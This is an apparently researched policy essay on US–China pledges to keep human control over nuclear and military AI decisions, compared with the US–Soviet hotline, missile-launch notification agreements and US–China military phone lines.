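
At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry both included this point in their accounts of the meeting. The leaders also said that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The commitment made in Lima was a narrower version of existing US policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. China's participation in Lima was new.

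The word "informing" matters because a nuclear decision depends on the steps before it. Satellites and radars might detect an apparent missile launch. Software would help judge whether it is real, and officers would brief the leader and recommend a response before the leader decides. Under the Lima wording, only that last step clearly needs a human. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an attack, and a president with ten minutes to decide ordered retaliation, the pledge would have been kept because a human made the decision, but it would not have prevented the retaliation.

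The two leaders did not define "control" either. It could mean that a leader weighs independent evidence before giving an order, or only that someone presses a button to confirm what a machine proposes. They also affirmed a "need", which is weaker than a promise to act.

Nobody outside the two governments can check whether they are keeping the pledge. The evidence would be in launch procedures and command software, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. An inspector who learned how an order travels from a leader to a missile crew would also learn where to interrupt it. The pledge came with no inspections or exchange of data.

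There is still some reason to believe the pledge. A leader who let a machine decide whether to use the country's most powerful weapons would give up personal control over them, and neither an American president nor the head of the Chinese Communist Party is likely to want that. Because the two sides' interests are close on this point, even a pledge that can't be verified or enforced can be credible. The same reasoning suggests that the pledge changed little, since both leaders would probably have kept the decision for themselves anyway.

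### From nuclear weapons to military AI in general

In September 2026, China's account of the Washington summit included a broader principle, that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan takes this as an echo of the Lima pledge. The principle covers every kind of AI but doesn't specify any decision that a human has to make. The passages she quotes from the White House fact sheet describe arrangements for the new talks and the incident channel.

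Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later was more specific about military use. But he described the agreement in three ways in a single interview with the television channel CNBC, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
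- "[N]o major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The differences between these versions affect which weapons a country could use. On a plain reading, the versions would apply to three invented cases as follows.

| Case | Human in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | Human involved in launching major operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun detects an incoming missile and shoots it down automatically | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
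| A general orders an air campaign, and AI then chooses and strikes the targets alone | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| AI begins a large missile strike by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first version is hard to take literally. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles for more than forty years, because a sailor may have only seconds to respond. If the sailor who switches the gun to automatic counts as "involved", then the general who orders an air campaign is involved in every strike that follows, and the first version would permit nearly everything the third does.

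Trump's remarks suggest that the leaders did not settle such questions. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, an article from a Hong Kong news site. So the vagueness may not result from careful drafting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour, and the leaders also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss.

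Only the American side has reported a military agreement. The official Chinese account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general remark about human control. A longer Chinese-language account by Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes the same remark and adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation.

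Even in Washington, the claim about military AI comes mainly from Bessent. Trump spoke more generally of wanting regulation (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*) and of "joint guardrails". According to Frudd, the Epoch Times asked the White House for more about the agreement but had no reply by publication. At the end of November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

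That day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration in Shenzhen, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear war. Human control of AI would have fitted beside the nuclear sentence, but its absence is only weak evidence against Bessent's account, because Russia was a party to the declaration and was not part of the agreement he described.

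Bessent also had a reason to present the talks favourably. Trump's trip produced few tangible victories, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Bessent counted the AI agreement among its major achievements. Xi may well have agreed during the talks to something like what Bessent described, since it is compatible with what China published. But an agreement that only one party has described is a poor basis for holding the other to account. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked a base without human approval, Beijing could point out that it had never published a promise about drones.

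### Are the statements empty?

Critics can point out that governments easily adopt and drop such texts. China supported the Call to Action in The Hague but declined the Blueprint in Seoul. The United States sponsored its own declaration in 2023 but rejected a similar text in 2026. Neither faced any obvious consequences. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

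Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers, including Putin, repeated the sentence in January 2022. Within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin had put his nuclear forces on higher alert. Western governments then quoted the sentence back at Moscow. The words were the same each time, so what followed must have depended on something else, such as whether the leaders already wanted to reduce the danger.

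Statements of restraint have not slowed the competition in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and afterwards Bessent told CNBC that America "must stay ahead". He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist interviewed by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If he is right, Chinese officials will probably ask whether each new proposal is meant to manage risks or to preserve that lead.

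Defenders of public statements reply that these statements set the terms for later talks. There is some evidence for this. In its 2021 paper, China urged countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", and the same phrase appeared in the joint wording from Lima three years later. "Human control" appeared in the 2021 paper, then in the nuclear pledge, and then at both meetings of autumn 2026. Negotiators who already share a phrase can spend their time on what it should cover. So far, however, the two governments have applied "human control" to more kinds of AI without defining it more precisely.

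A public commitment can also bind the officials who work under it. In December 2024, a month after Lima, the US Congress wrote into its annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. An officer who objects to an automated system can now cite that law. But legislators had been working on the bill for months before Lima, so the pledge to China can't have been the main reason for it.

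For other weapons, the American commitment is less secure because it rests largely on Pentagon policy, which a secretary can rewrite. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd notes that Congress has not passed them. In China, outsiders can hardly tell whether a statement from Xi changes what the army buys or how it trains.

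The best evidence that a pledge can expose a later breach is another pledge between Washington and Beijing. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. The following June the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. Most of the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge, so other causes, such as American indictments of Chinese officers, probably contributed. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

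The pledge's effect did not last, but it gave Joyce a standard to measure China against. He could use it only because the thefts were from American companies, which could find traces of the intruders on their own networks. If a government broke a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, other countries would have no similar evidence, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. They would be more likely to learn of the breach from a defector, a leak, or a published doctrine that plainly contradicts the promise.

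Governments also behave as if endorsing these texts would constrain them somewhat. Fifty of the 85 countries at A Coruña declined to endorse a non-binding document. If they had thought it meaningless, they could have signed it and taken the credit. Brekelmans said they feared limiting themselves, which suggests that they expected their own officials, courts or voters to take the words seriously. That fear is probably weaker where courts and voters have less power over the armed forces, so signing may constrain the Chinese government less than the Dutch one.

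A jointly published sentence would be harder for either side to disown than Bessent's remarks on television. According to Ng, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where they could publish one.

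## The US–Soviet hotline and missile-launch notices

The US–Soviet hotline let one leader explain a single event to the other, and each launch notice announced a single missile launch. Because each message covered so little, the two governments could be exact about it and still keep nearly everything else secret. A promise to keep AI under human control is much broader, since it covers years of conduct that a rival can't observe.

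### The line that opened in 1963

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, letters between the two leaders took too long to keep up with events. On 26 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a 3,000-word letter offering a settlement. The Americans took about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A second, more aggressive letter arrived the next morning, when they had barely prepared an answer to the first. Kennedy answered the first letter as if he had never received the second. This worked, but he had to guess which letter to treat as Soviet policy.

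At disarmament talks in Geneva that December, the United States proposed a direct link. It suggested reserving the link for emergencies, but saw no need to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use it. The two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

Officials first considered a telephone but chose teleprinters, which send typed text over a wire, because a telephone call could have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated, so the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of equipment for Russian text and received four sets for English.

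Messages went by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, served as a backup and let the operators coordinate. The backup was useful, since a Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a bulldozer. Operators tested both circuits every day. The first American test message was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which contains every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sunset in Moscow.

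Under the memorandum, each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither leader had to answer. The US–China military phone lines also don't require either side to answer.

### Encryption that exposed no secrets

The two sides had to encrypt the line because it crossed several other countries, but sharing a cipher machine was risky. If the Americans had installed one of their own secret machines in Moscow, Soviet engineers could have taken it apart and looked for ways to attack others like it. Neither side would have trusted a machine that only the other understood.

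They solved the problem with one-time tapes, which keep messages secret even if everyone knows how the machine works:

1. Each government punched random characters into strips of paper, called key tapes, for the messages it was going to send. It made two identical copies of each.
2. It kept one copy. A courier took the other to its embassy in the rival's capital, and the embassy delivered it to the terminal there.
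3. When an operator sent a message, the machine combined each character with the next character on the key tape and transmitted the result.
4. The machine at the other end combined that result with the same character on its own copy of the tape, which recovered the original.
5. The operators never used that stretch of tape again.

The teleprinters represented each character as a row of five positions, each with a hole (1) or without one (0). The machine wrote a 1 wherever the message and the key differed and a 0 wherever they matched. The letter A might have travelled as follows.

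| Step | Character | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The sender types | A | 11000 |
| The key tape has | P | 01101 |
| The machine transmits | Y | 10101 |
| The receiver's key tape has | P | 01101 |
| The receiver's machine prints | A | 11000 |

An eavesdropper who intercepts the Y can't tell what it stands for. The machine would also have transmitted a Y if the message had contained a T and the key tape an S. Every other letter is possible too, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, provided that the tape is truly random, nobody else has a copy and the operators use it only once.

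Because the secrecy depended entirely on the tapes, both ends could use an ordinary machine, the ETCRRM, which a Norwegian company sold commercially. The United States supplied four of them to Moscow with spare parts and instructions, and the Soviet Union paid for them. According to Crypto Museum, each government made its own tapes because the Soviets insisted on producing their own keys. Neither government had to rely on the other's random characters or reveal how it encrypted anything else. When the line moved to fax machines in the 1980s, IBM personal computers encrypted the messages with the same kind of one-time keys.

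Encryption kept third parties from reading the messages, but the leaders still had to decide whether to believe them.

### The Six-Day War

The line carried no substantive message for almost four years. The first came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. By 10 June, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, had exchanged 20 messages, including a telegram from the US secretary of state that the Americans re-sent over the line. The United States has since declassified the messages, and Simon and Simon compared them day by day with other records of the crisis.

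Neither leader used the line in the weeks before the war. The Soviet Union had helped cause the crisis in May by giving Egypt false information that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. The leaders exchanged letters later that month, but through ordinary diplomatic channels.

On the first day of the war, Kosygin wrote that he wanted the fighting to end and asked Johnson to "exert appropriate influence on the Government of Israel". The White House had no terminal, so Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had the line connected there from the Pentagon. Kosygin's message arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m., and Johnson's reply reached Moscow at 8:59, according to the typed notation on his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). The exchange took an hour, including the translation of Kosygin's message.

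Kosygin did not say what the Soviet Union would do to bring about peace. He mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had joined the war hours earlier. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders had prepared the text before the war and sent it partly to gain time for the Arab armies, but they concede that Moscow may not yet have known that Syria and Jordan were fighting.

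The next day, Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the war. He told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its navy's ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the attack on Egypt, and they reported that none had. The accusation then disappeared from the Soviet media. Johnson settled a factual dispute without revealing anything about his fleet, because he pointed Kosygin to evidence the Soviet government already had.

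But Kosygin never told Johnson the result of the inquiry. American diplomats kept rebutting the charge at the United Nations and in Moscow, and on 7 June Johnson complained that it had led to mob attacks on US embassies and caused seven Arab countries to break off relations. Simon and Simon note that the Soviet side would have lost a small bargaining advantage by telling Johnson.

On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that aircraft from a US carrier were flying to the scene only to investigate. Without this explanation, Soviet or Egyptian forces might have thought that the United States was entering the war. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Johnson had described the *Liberty* as an auxiliary ship. He left out that it gathered intelligence by intercepting radio signals,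 which Kosygin did not need to know to understand why the planes were flying.

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israel advanced into Syria. Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". In the White House Situation Room, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. McNamara asked whether the US Sixth Fleet should turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and CIA director Richard Helms agreed that it should, and the fleet turned.

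Johnson did not threaten Kosygin in return or mention the fleet in his messages. His advisers expected the Soviet vessels following the fleet to report its change of course, so moving it sent a credible warning while his messages stayed conciliatory. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus, and asked him to put pressure on Syria. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

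Later that month, Johnson told Kosygin that by using the line they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon accept this only in part, because Kosygin also used the line to make his threat. They attribute the peaceful outcome mainly to American officials' restraint. By then, Israel had also taken the Golan Heights from Syria, so it had less reason to keep fighting.

They also argue that the line's speed could be a disadvantage. On 10 June, a KGB officer was supposed to find out over lunch with an American official how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time the two met, the situation had changed. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without his report.

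Fast contact between leaders was also of limited use when their diplomats were slower. On 6 June, Kosygin's message reached Johnson ten hours after the Soviet leadership had decided its ceasefire terms. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations was waiting for instructions, until a Soviet deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming. The ambassadors then negotiated the ceasefire resolution. Kosygin used the hotline 45 minutes later to give Johnson the news, which he already had.

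### The war of 1973

Scholars have had less access to the hotline messages of later crises, but declassified American papers and memoirs show how the two governments communicated during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. After the United Nations called for a ceasefire on 22 October, Israeli forces continued to surround an Egyptian army. The next day, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to accuse Israel of breaking the ceasefire. President Richard Nixon promised to stop the Israelis, but told Brezhnev that, according to American information, Egypt was to blame.

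The most serious message of the war did not go over the hotline. In a letter on the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send troops together to enforce the ceasefire. He warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone, but didn't say what that would involve. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, read the letter by telephone to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger.

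Late that night, American officials put US forces around the world on a higher alert. They did not tell Moscow, because they expected Soviet intelligence to notice. They sent Nixon's reply through the Soviet embassy the next morning. Brezhnev did not carry out his threat, and the crisis eased as the United Nations organised a peacekeeping force.

The hotline did not prevent a nuclear alert in this case, and the embassy was fast enough for the most important messages. Historians disagree about whether Brezhnev meant to send troops. If he was bluffing, neither the alert nor the exchange of messages did much to stop him.

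### From accident reports to launch notices

Notifications leave a government less discretion than a hotline does. The first agreement to require them for nuclear weapons grew out of the arms limitation talks that began in 1969. According to Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, the Soviet side wanted restrictions on submarines and common action against attacks by third parties, among other measures. The Americans proposed notifications instead. The agreement of September 1971 requires the two governments to notify each other of three kinds of event:

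- accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation
- unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war
- planned missile launches that will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party

Launches are the easiest of these to report because the government plans them and knows the details. Reporting an accident means admitting a failure, perhaps before anyone understands it. However, the launch rule covered only launches that went beyond a country's own territory and toward its rival.

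In September 1987, the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers have translators and experts on staff and their own communications link, which opened in April 1988 and originally also used one-time tapes. Officials there can exchange routine messages without involving a president.

The next agreement, which the two sides signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, gave the centres regular notices to send. It requires at least 24 hours' notice through the centres of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction, according to the Reagan Library (1988) fact sheet. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan had proposed notice of all such launches, but the Soviet Union had refused to consider it separately from a treaty on strategic weapons.

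The text, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, asks for very little.

| Field | What the sender gives | What the sender can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The planned launch date, with the notice valid for four days | The hour, and any cancellation or any delay within the four days |
| Launch area, on land | The area of the launch, such as a test range | The particular silo or launcher |
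| Launch area, at sea | A quarter of an ocean, or a named sea or bay | The submarine's identity and exact position |
| Impact area | Coordinates of the area or areas where the missile's payload should land | The missile's accuracy, since the sender chooses the size of the area |

The notice has no field for the type of missile, the purpose of the test, the number of warheads or the result. A submarine is safe only while its enemies can't find it, so revealing its precise launch position a day in advance would have been a serious disclosure. The negotiators therefore required only the quarter of the ocean it would launch from, which is enough for officers at a warning centre to connect a launch with the notice, but far too large an area to search.

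The receiving country can check the notice using its own satellites, which can detect the heat of the launch, and its radars, which may be able to track the missile. A government could try to disguise an attack as a test, but a notice of one missile flying from a test range to empty ocean would not explain a dozen missiles flying towards the other country's cities. A notice that covers several launches in the same period is easier to abuse, a concern that Alberque and colleagues raise about a similar agreement between India and Pakistan.

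### When the two sides shared performance data

Washington and Moscow went much further in START, the strategic arms reduction treaty they signed in 1991. It required each government to give the other access to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits to its engineers during a test flight. This very sensitive capability data includes the missile's speed and acceleration, the performance of each stage and the behaviour of its guidance system.

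The two sides accepted the exposure because they had agreed to limit things a satellite photograph could not show. START limited both the total weight each side's missiles could carry and the number of warheads. An analyst who knows how a missile accelerates can estimate the weight it carries. Data from the section that releases the warheads can show how many it is designed to release.

The two sides could also intercept each other's transmissions, so START included rules to stop them from making this harder. Before a test, the launching side had to tell the other the type of missile, the radio frequencies it would use and how the signal would carry the data. Normally it could not encrypt the data, or record it on board in a capsule instead of broadcasting it. The treaty allowed a few exceptions, which the launching side had to announce in advance.

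Alberque and colleagues note that these provisions lapsed when START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and included a much smaller exchange. The two countries shared telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and each chose which of its own launches to include. A country could therefore withhold telemetry from a missile it particularly wanted to protect.

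Verifying New START depended less on telemetry, because the treaty did not limit the weight that missiles could carry and inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile by visiting its base. Sharing telemetry had become a general gesture of openness, and both governments were willing to share less for that purpose than they had for verification.

| Arrangement | Information about a test | Main protection for the sender |
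|---|---|---|
| 1988 agreement | Date, launch area and impact area | Broad areas and no performance data |
| START | The same, plus the missile type and flight data from nearly all tests | A few permitted exceptions |
| New START | Advance notice, plus flight data from at most five launches a year | The sender chose the launches |

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars.

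The radar crews saw a fast object climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might patrol. The rocket was bigger and flew much higher than the ones they usually saw from Andøya, and it dropped its stages as a missile would. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded the radars just before other missiles arrived. The crews had only minutes to decide what it was, and they passed on a warning.

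The alert went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase he would use to communicate with commanders about a nuclear strike. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, as the scientists had planned.

The failure happened inside the Russian government, where the notice reached officials in one ministry but not the radar crews who needed it. Nobody had lied or kept anything secret. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because the rocket was neither Russian nor American and carried no weapon.

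How close the world came to war that day is uncertain. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, and some specialists suspect he exaggerated the episode to appear strong. There is no public evidence that he considered ordering a strike. Even on the more cautious accounts, Yeltsin received a false alarm that a working notification system should have prevented.

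### The joint centre that never opened

The incident added to American and Russian interest in sharing information about missile launches. In September 1998, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to exchange data from their early-warning systems. American and Russian officers worked together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case computers that misread the date produced false warnings. In June 2000, the two governments signed a memorandum to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

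They planned to staff it day and night with 16 Americans and 19 Russians, plus 62 Russian support workers. Each side would report launches its sensors had detected, starting with both countries' long-range missiles and later adding shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. In a case like the one in 1995, a Russian officer who saw an unexplained rocket could have asked the American at the next desk what the US satellites had detected.

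This kind of exchange carries a different risk from a launch notice, because a government that reports what its sensors have detected also reveals something about how well they work. A rival could compare the reports with its own records of a launch to find what the sensors miss. The planned reports would have given times, areas and directions, but only a general class of missile.

In December 2000, the two sides signed a second memorandum, on notices before and after launches. It would have covered many more missiles than the 1988 agreement, as well as rockets carrying satellites. A government would have had to give notice between 24 hours and 30 days before the launch period began, and to confirm the launch within 48 hours afterwards.

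Neither plan came into operation. Talks on carrying them out stalled in 2001, when President George W. Bush took office and gave missile defence priority over joint measures. The two sides also disagreed about funding, taxes and liability for damage. Russia refused to start the new notices while the United States and its allies continued to develop missile defences in Europe. Negotiators tried again under President Barack Obama but dropped the effort after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

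The 1988 agreement was simpler in almost every way. It needed no new building, foreign staff in Moscow or satellite data. It also worked separately from the dispute over missile defence, which each side saw as a matter of its own survival.

### What continues in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Several notification agreements have outlived it.

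| Agreement | Content | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Warnings of dangerous activities at sea, rules for ships and aircraft, and yearly meetings | Still in force |
| Missile launches, 1988 | Notice of long-range missile launches | In force; both sides appear to comply |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 | Two weeks' notice of one major bomber exercise a year | In force |
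| New START, 2011 | Notices, inspections and flight data | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Shared early-warning data | Never opened |

The launch notices continued even after Russia stopped carrying out New START in 2023 and the United States then withheld some of its own data. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the notices required by New START would end but that Russia would keep to the 1988 procedures. He said this would preserve "a certain level of transparency and predictability", according to China Daily.

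In November 2024, Russia also notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia had not been obliged to give notice, because the missile was intermediate-range, and that it sent the warning about 30 minutes before the launch. The warning came too late to meet the 24-hour rule, but Washington learned from it that the missile was not the start of an attack on the United States or its allies.

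Outsiders can't fully check whether the notices continue, because the two governments keep them confidential. The US State Department reported in April 2025 that the 1988 and 1989 agreements remained in force independently of New START. Neither side has accused the other of breaking the rules since February 2026, and from this Alberque and colleagues infer that both have complied. That is reasonable but weak evidence, since a government might prefer to complain in private.

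### Why notices worked, and what they changed

Each government can usually detect the other's missile launches, so it would notice if the other often failed to announce them. An honest record of notices therefore has some value. The two governments could also agree on what counted as a launch without much argument. But an AI accident may leave no trace that a rival can detect, and officials may disagree about whether it was an accident.

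Even missile-launch notices depend on how an agreement defines what must be announced. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, but left out cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere like aircraft. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate.

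Having only two parties also helped the American and Soviet agreements. Each knew whom to blame for a missing notice, and each wanted the other's notices enough to keep sending its own. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement on ballistic missiles and space rockets, has about 150 member states but a poorer record of notification. China has never joined, and the United States delayed its notices while it waited for the 2000 plans to take effect. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States had not sent any. The United States began sending notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

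State ownership also made it easier to give notice of launches. The armed forces owned the missiles and scheduled the tests, so the government could get the date and place of a launch from its own officers without depending on a private company to report them.

The evidence that the hotline and launch notices changed outcomes is strongest for small misunderstandings. In 1967, Soviet newspapers dropped a false charge after Johnson's message, and Kosygin told Egypt about the aircraft flying to the *Liberty*. In April 2022, two months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia gave notice before testing a new intercontinental missile, the Sarmat. The Pentagon said it was not surprised by the test and did not consider it a threat.

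It is much harder to show that a notice has ever prevented a war. Warning officers might recognise most tests without one, from the number of missiles, the launch site and the direction of flight. Governments also do not always think a notice is enough. In March 2022, the United States postponed a Minuteman III test that it could have announced as usual, because it feared that Russia might misinterpret the launch at a tense moment.

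Alberque and colleagues take the survival of the 1988 agreement as proof that modest, clearly defined measures can outlast a collapse in relations, and they recommend similar arrangements with China. A sceptic could reply that the agreement lasted because neither government has to change its weapons or plans to comply, and that compliance therefore reveals little about how either would behave in a crisis. But the notices were never meant to reveal that. An officer who sees a missile rise from a Russian test range needs to know only whether Moscow announced it. The radar crews lacked this information about the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

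## US–China military phone lines and why they went unanswered

In 1967, Kosygin and Johnson used their hotline because each wanted the other to hear from him quickly. The United States and China have set up emergency channels since 1998, but in several crises Chinese leaders and officers did not take American calls. Many accounts suggest more certainty than there is about which calls they ignored and on which lines.

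### The channels

| Channel | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| Presidential line | April 1998 | Secure calls between the two leaders |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008, with video added in 2015 | Encrypted calls between senior defence officials |
| Two memoranda | 2014 | Notice of major military activities, and rules for encounters between ships and aircraft |
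| Cyber hotline | 2016 | Calls about cybercrime and related issues |
| Crisis communication working group | October 2020 | Meetings on how to communicate in a crisis |

The Pentagon announced the Defense Telephone Link after years of talks (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April 2008 and congratulated China's new defence minister on his promotion (*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

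The working group has no phone line of its own. It first met by video a few days before the 2020 US election, amid rumours of an American attack on islands that China claims, which South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* called unfounded. It met for the fourth time in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, but the Pentagon gave no details, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*.

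Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting from Hong Kong, cites unnamed sources as saying that China proposed the memorandum and was keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. A Global Times (2026) article published the day after the Shenzhen summit mentions plans for an "action plan" on the relationship, but no signed memorandum.

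### Does a call need 48 hours' notice?

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' advance notice. This is the norm for routine calls, but the rules make an exception for emergencies. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex that both militaries accepted, allows either side to request a call in a crisis without advance notice. The procedure is as follows:

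1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. It names both callers and gives the reason for the call and a time.
2. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and may say yes or no.
3. If the official it asked for is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone of lower rank.
4. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal.

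The annex allows a government to put off a call for up to two days, though the two sides can go faster if they want to. A minister can also decline a call without breaking any commitment.

### Four crises and the evidence

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton tried that weekend to reach President Jiang Zemin and tell him the bombing was a mistake, but he couldn't get through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). China suspended high-level military exchanges. On 13 May the Chinese ambassador told the White House that Jiang was ready to talk, and the two presidents spoke the next day.

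Jiang kept Clinton waiting for nearly a week before talking to him. American newspapers reported the delay as it happened, and *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that the call took place on 14 May at Clinton's request. A year later Jiang used the same line to call Clinton and thank him for getting a trade bill through the House of Representatives, Wilkison reported from Beijing in *Jiang-Clinton* (2000).

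The evidence that a hotline went unanswered is weakest for the Hainan collision. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter hit a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew. Karson and Koh say calls on the presidential line went unanswered, but *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) says nobody used that line. The Defense Telephone Link didn't exist yet.

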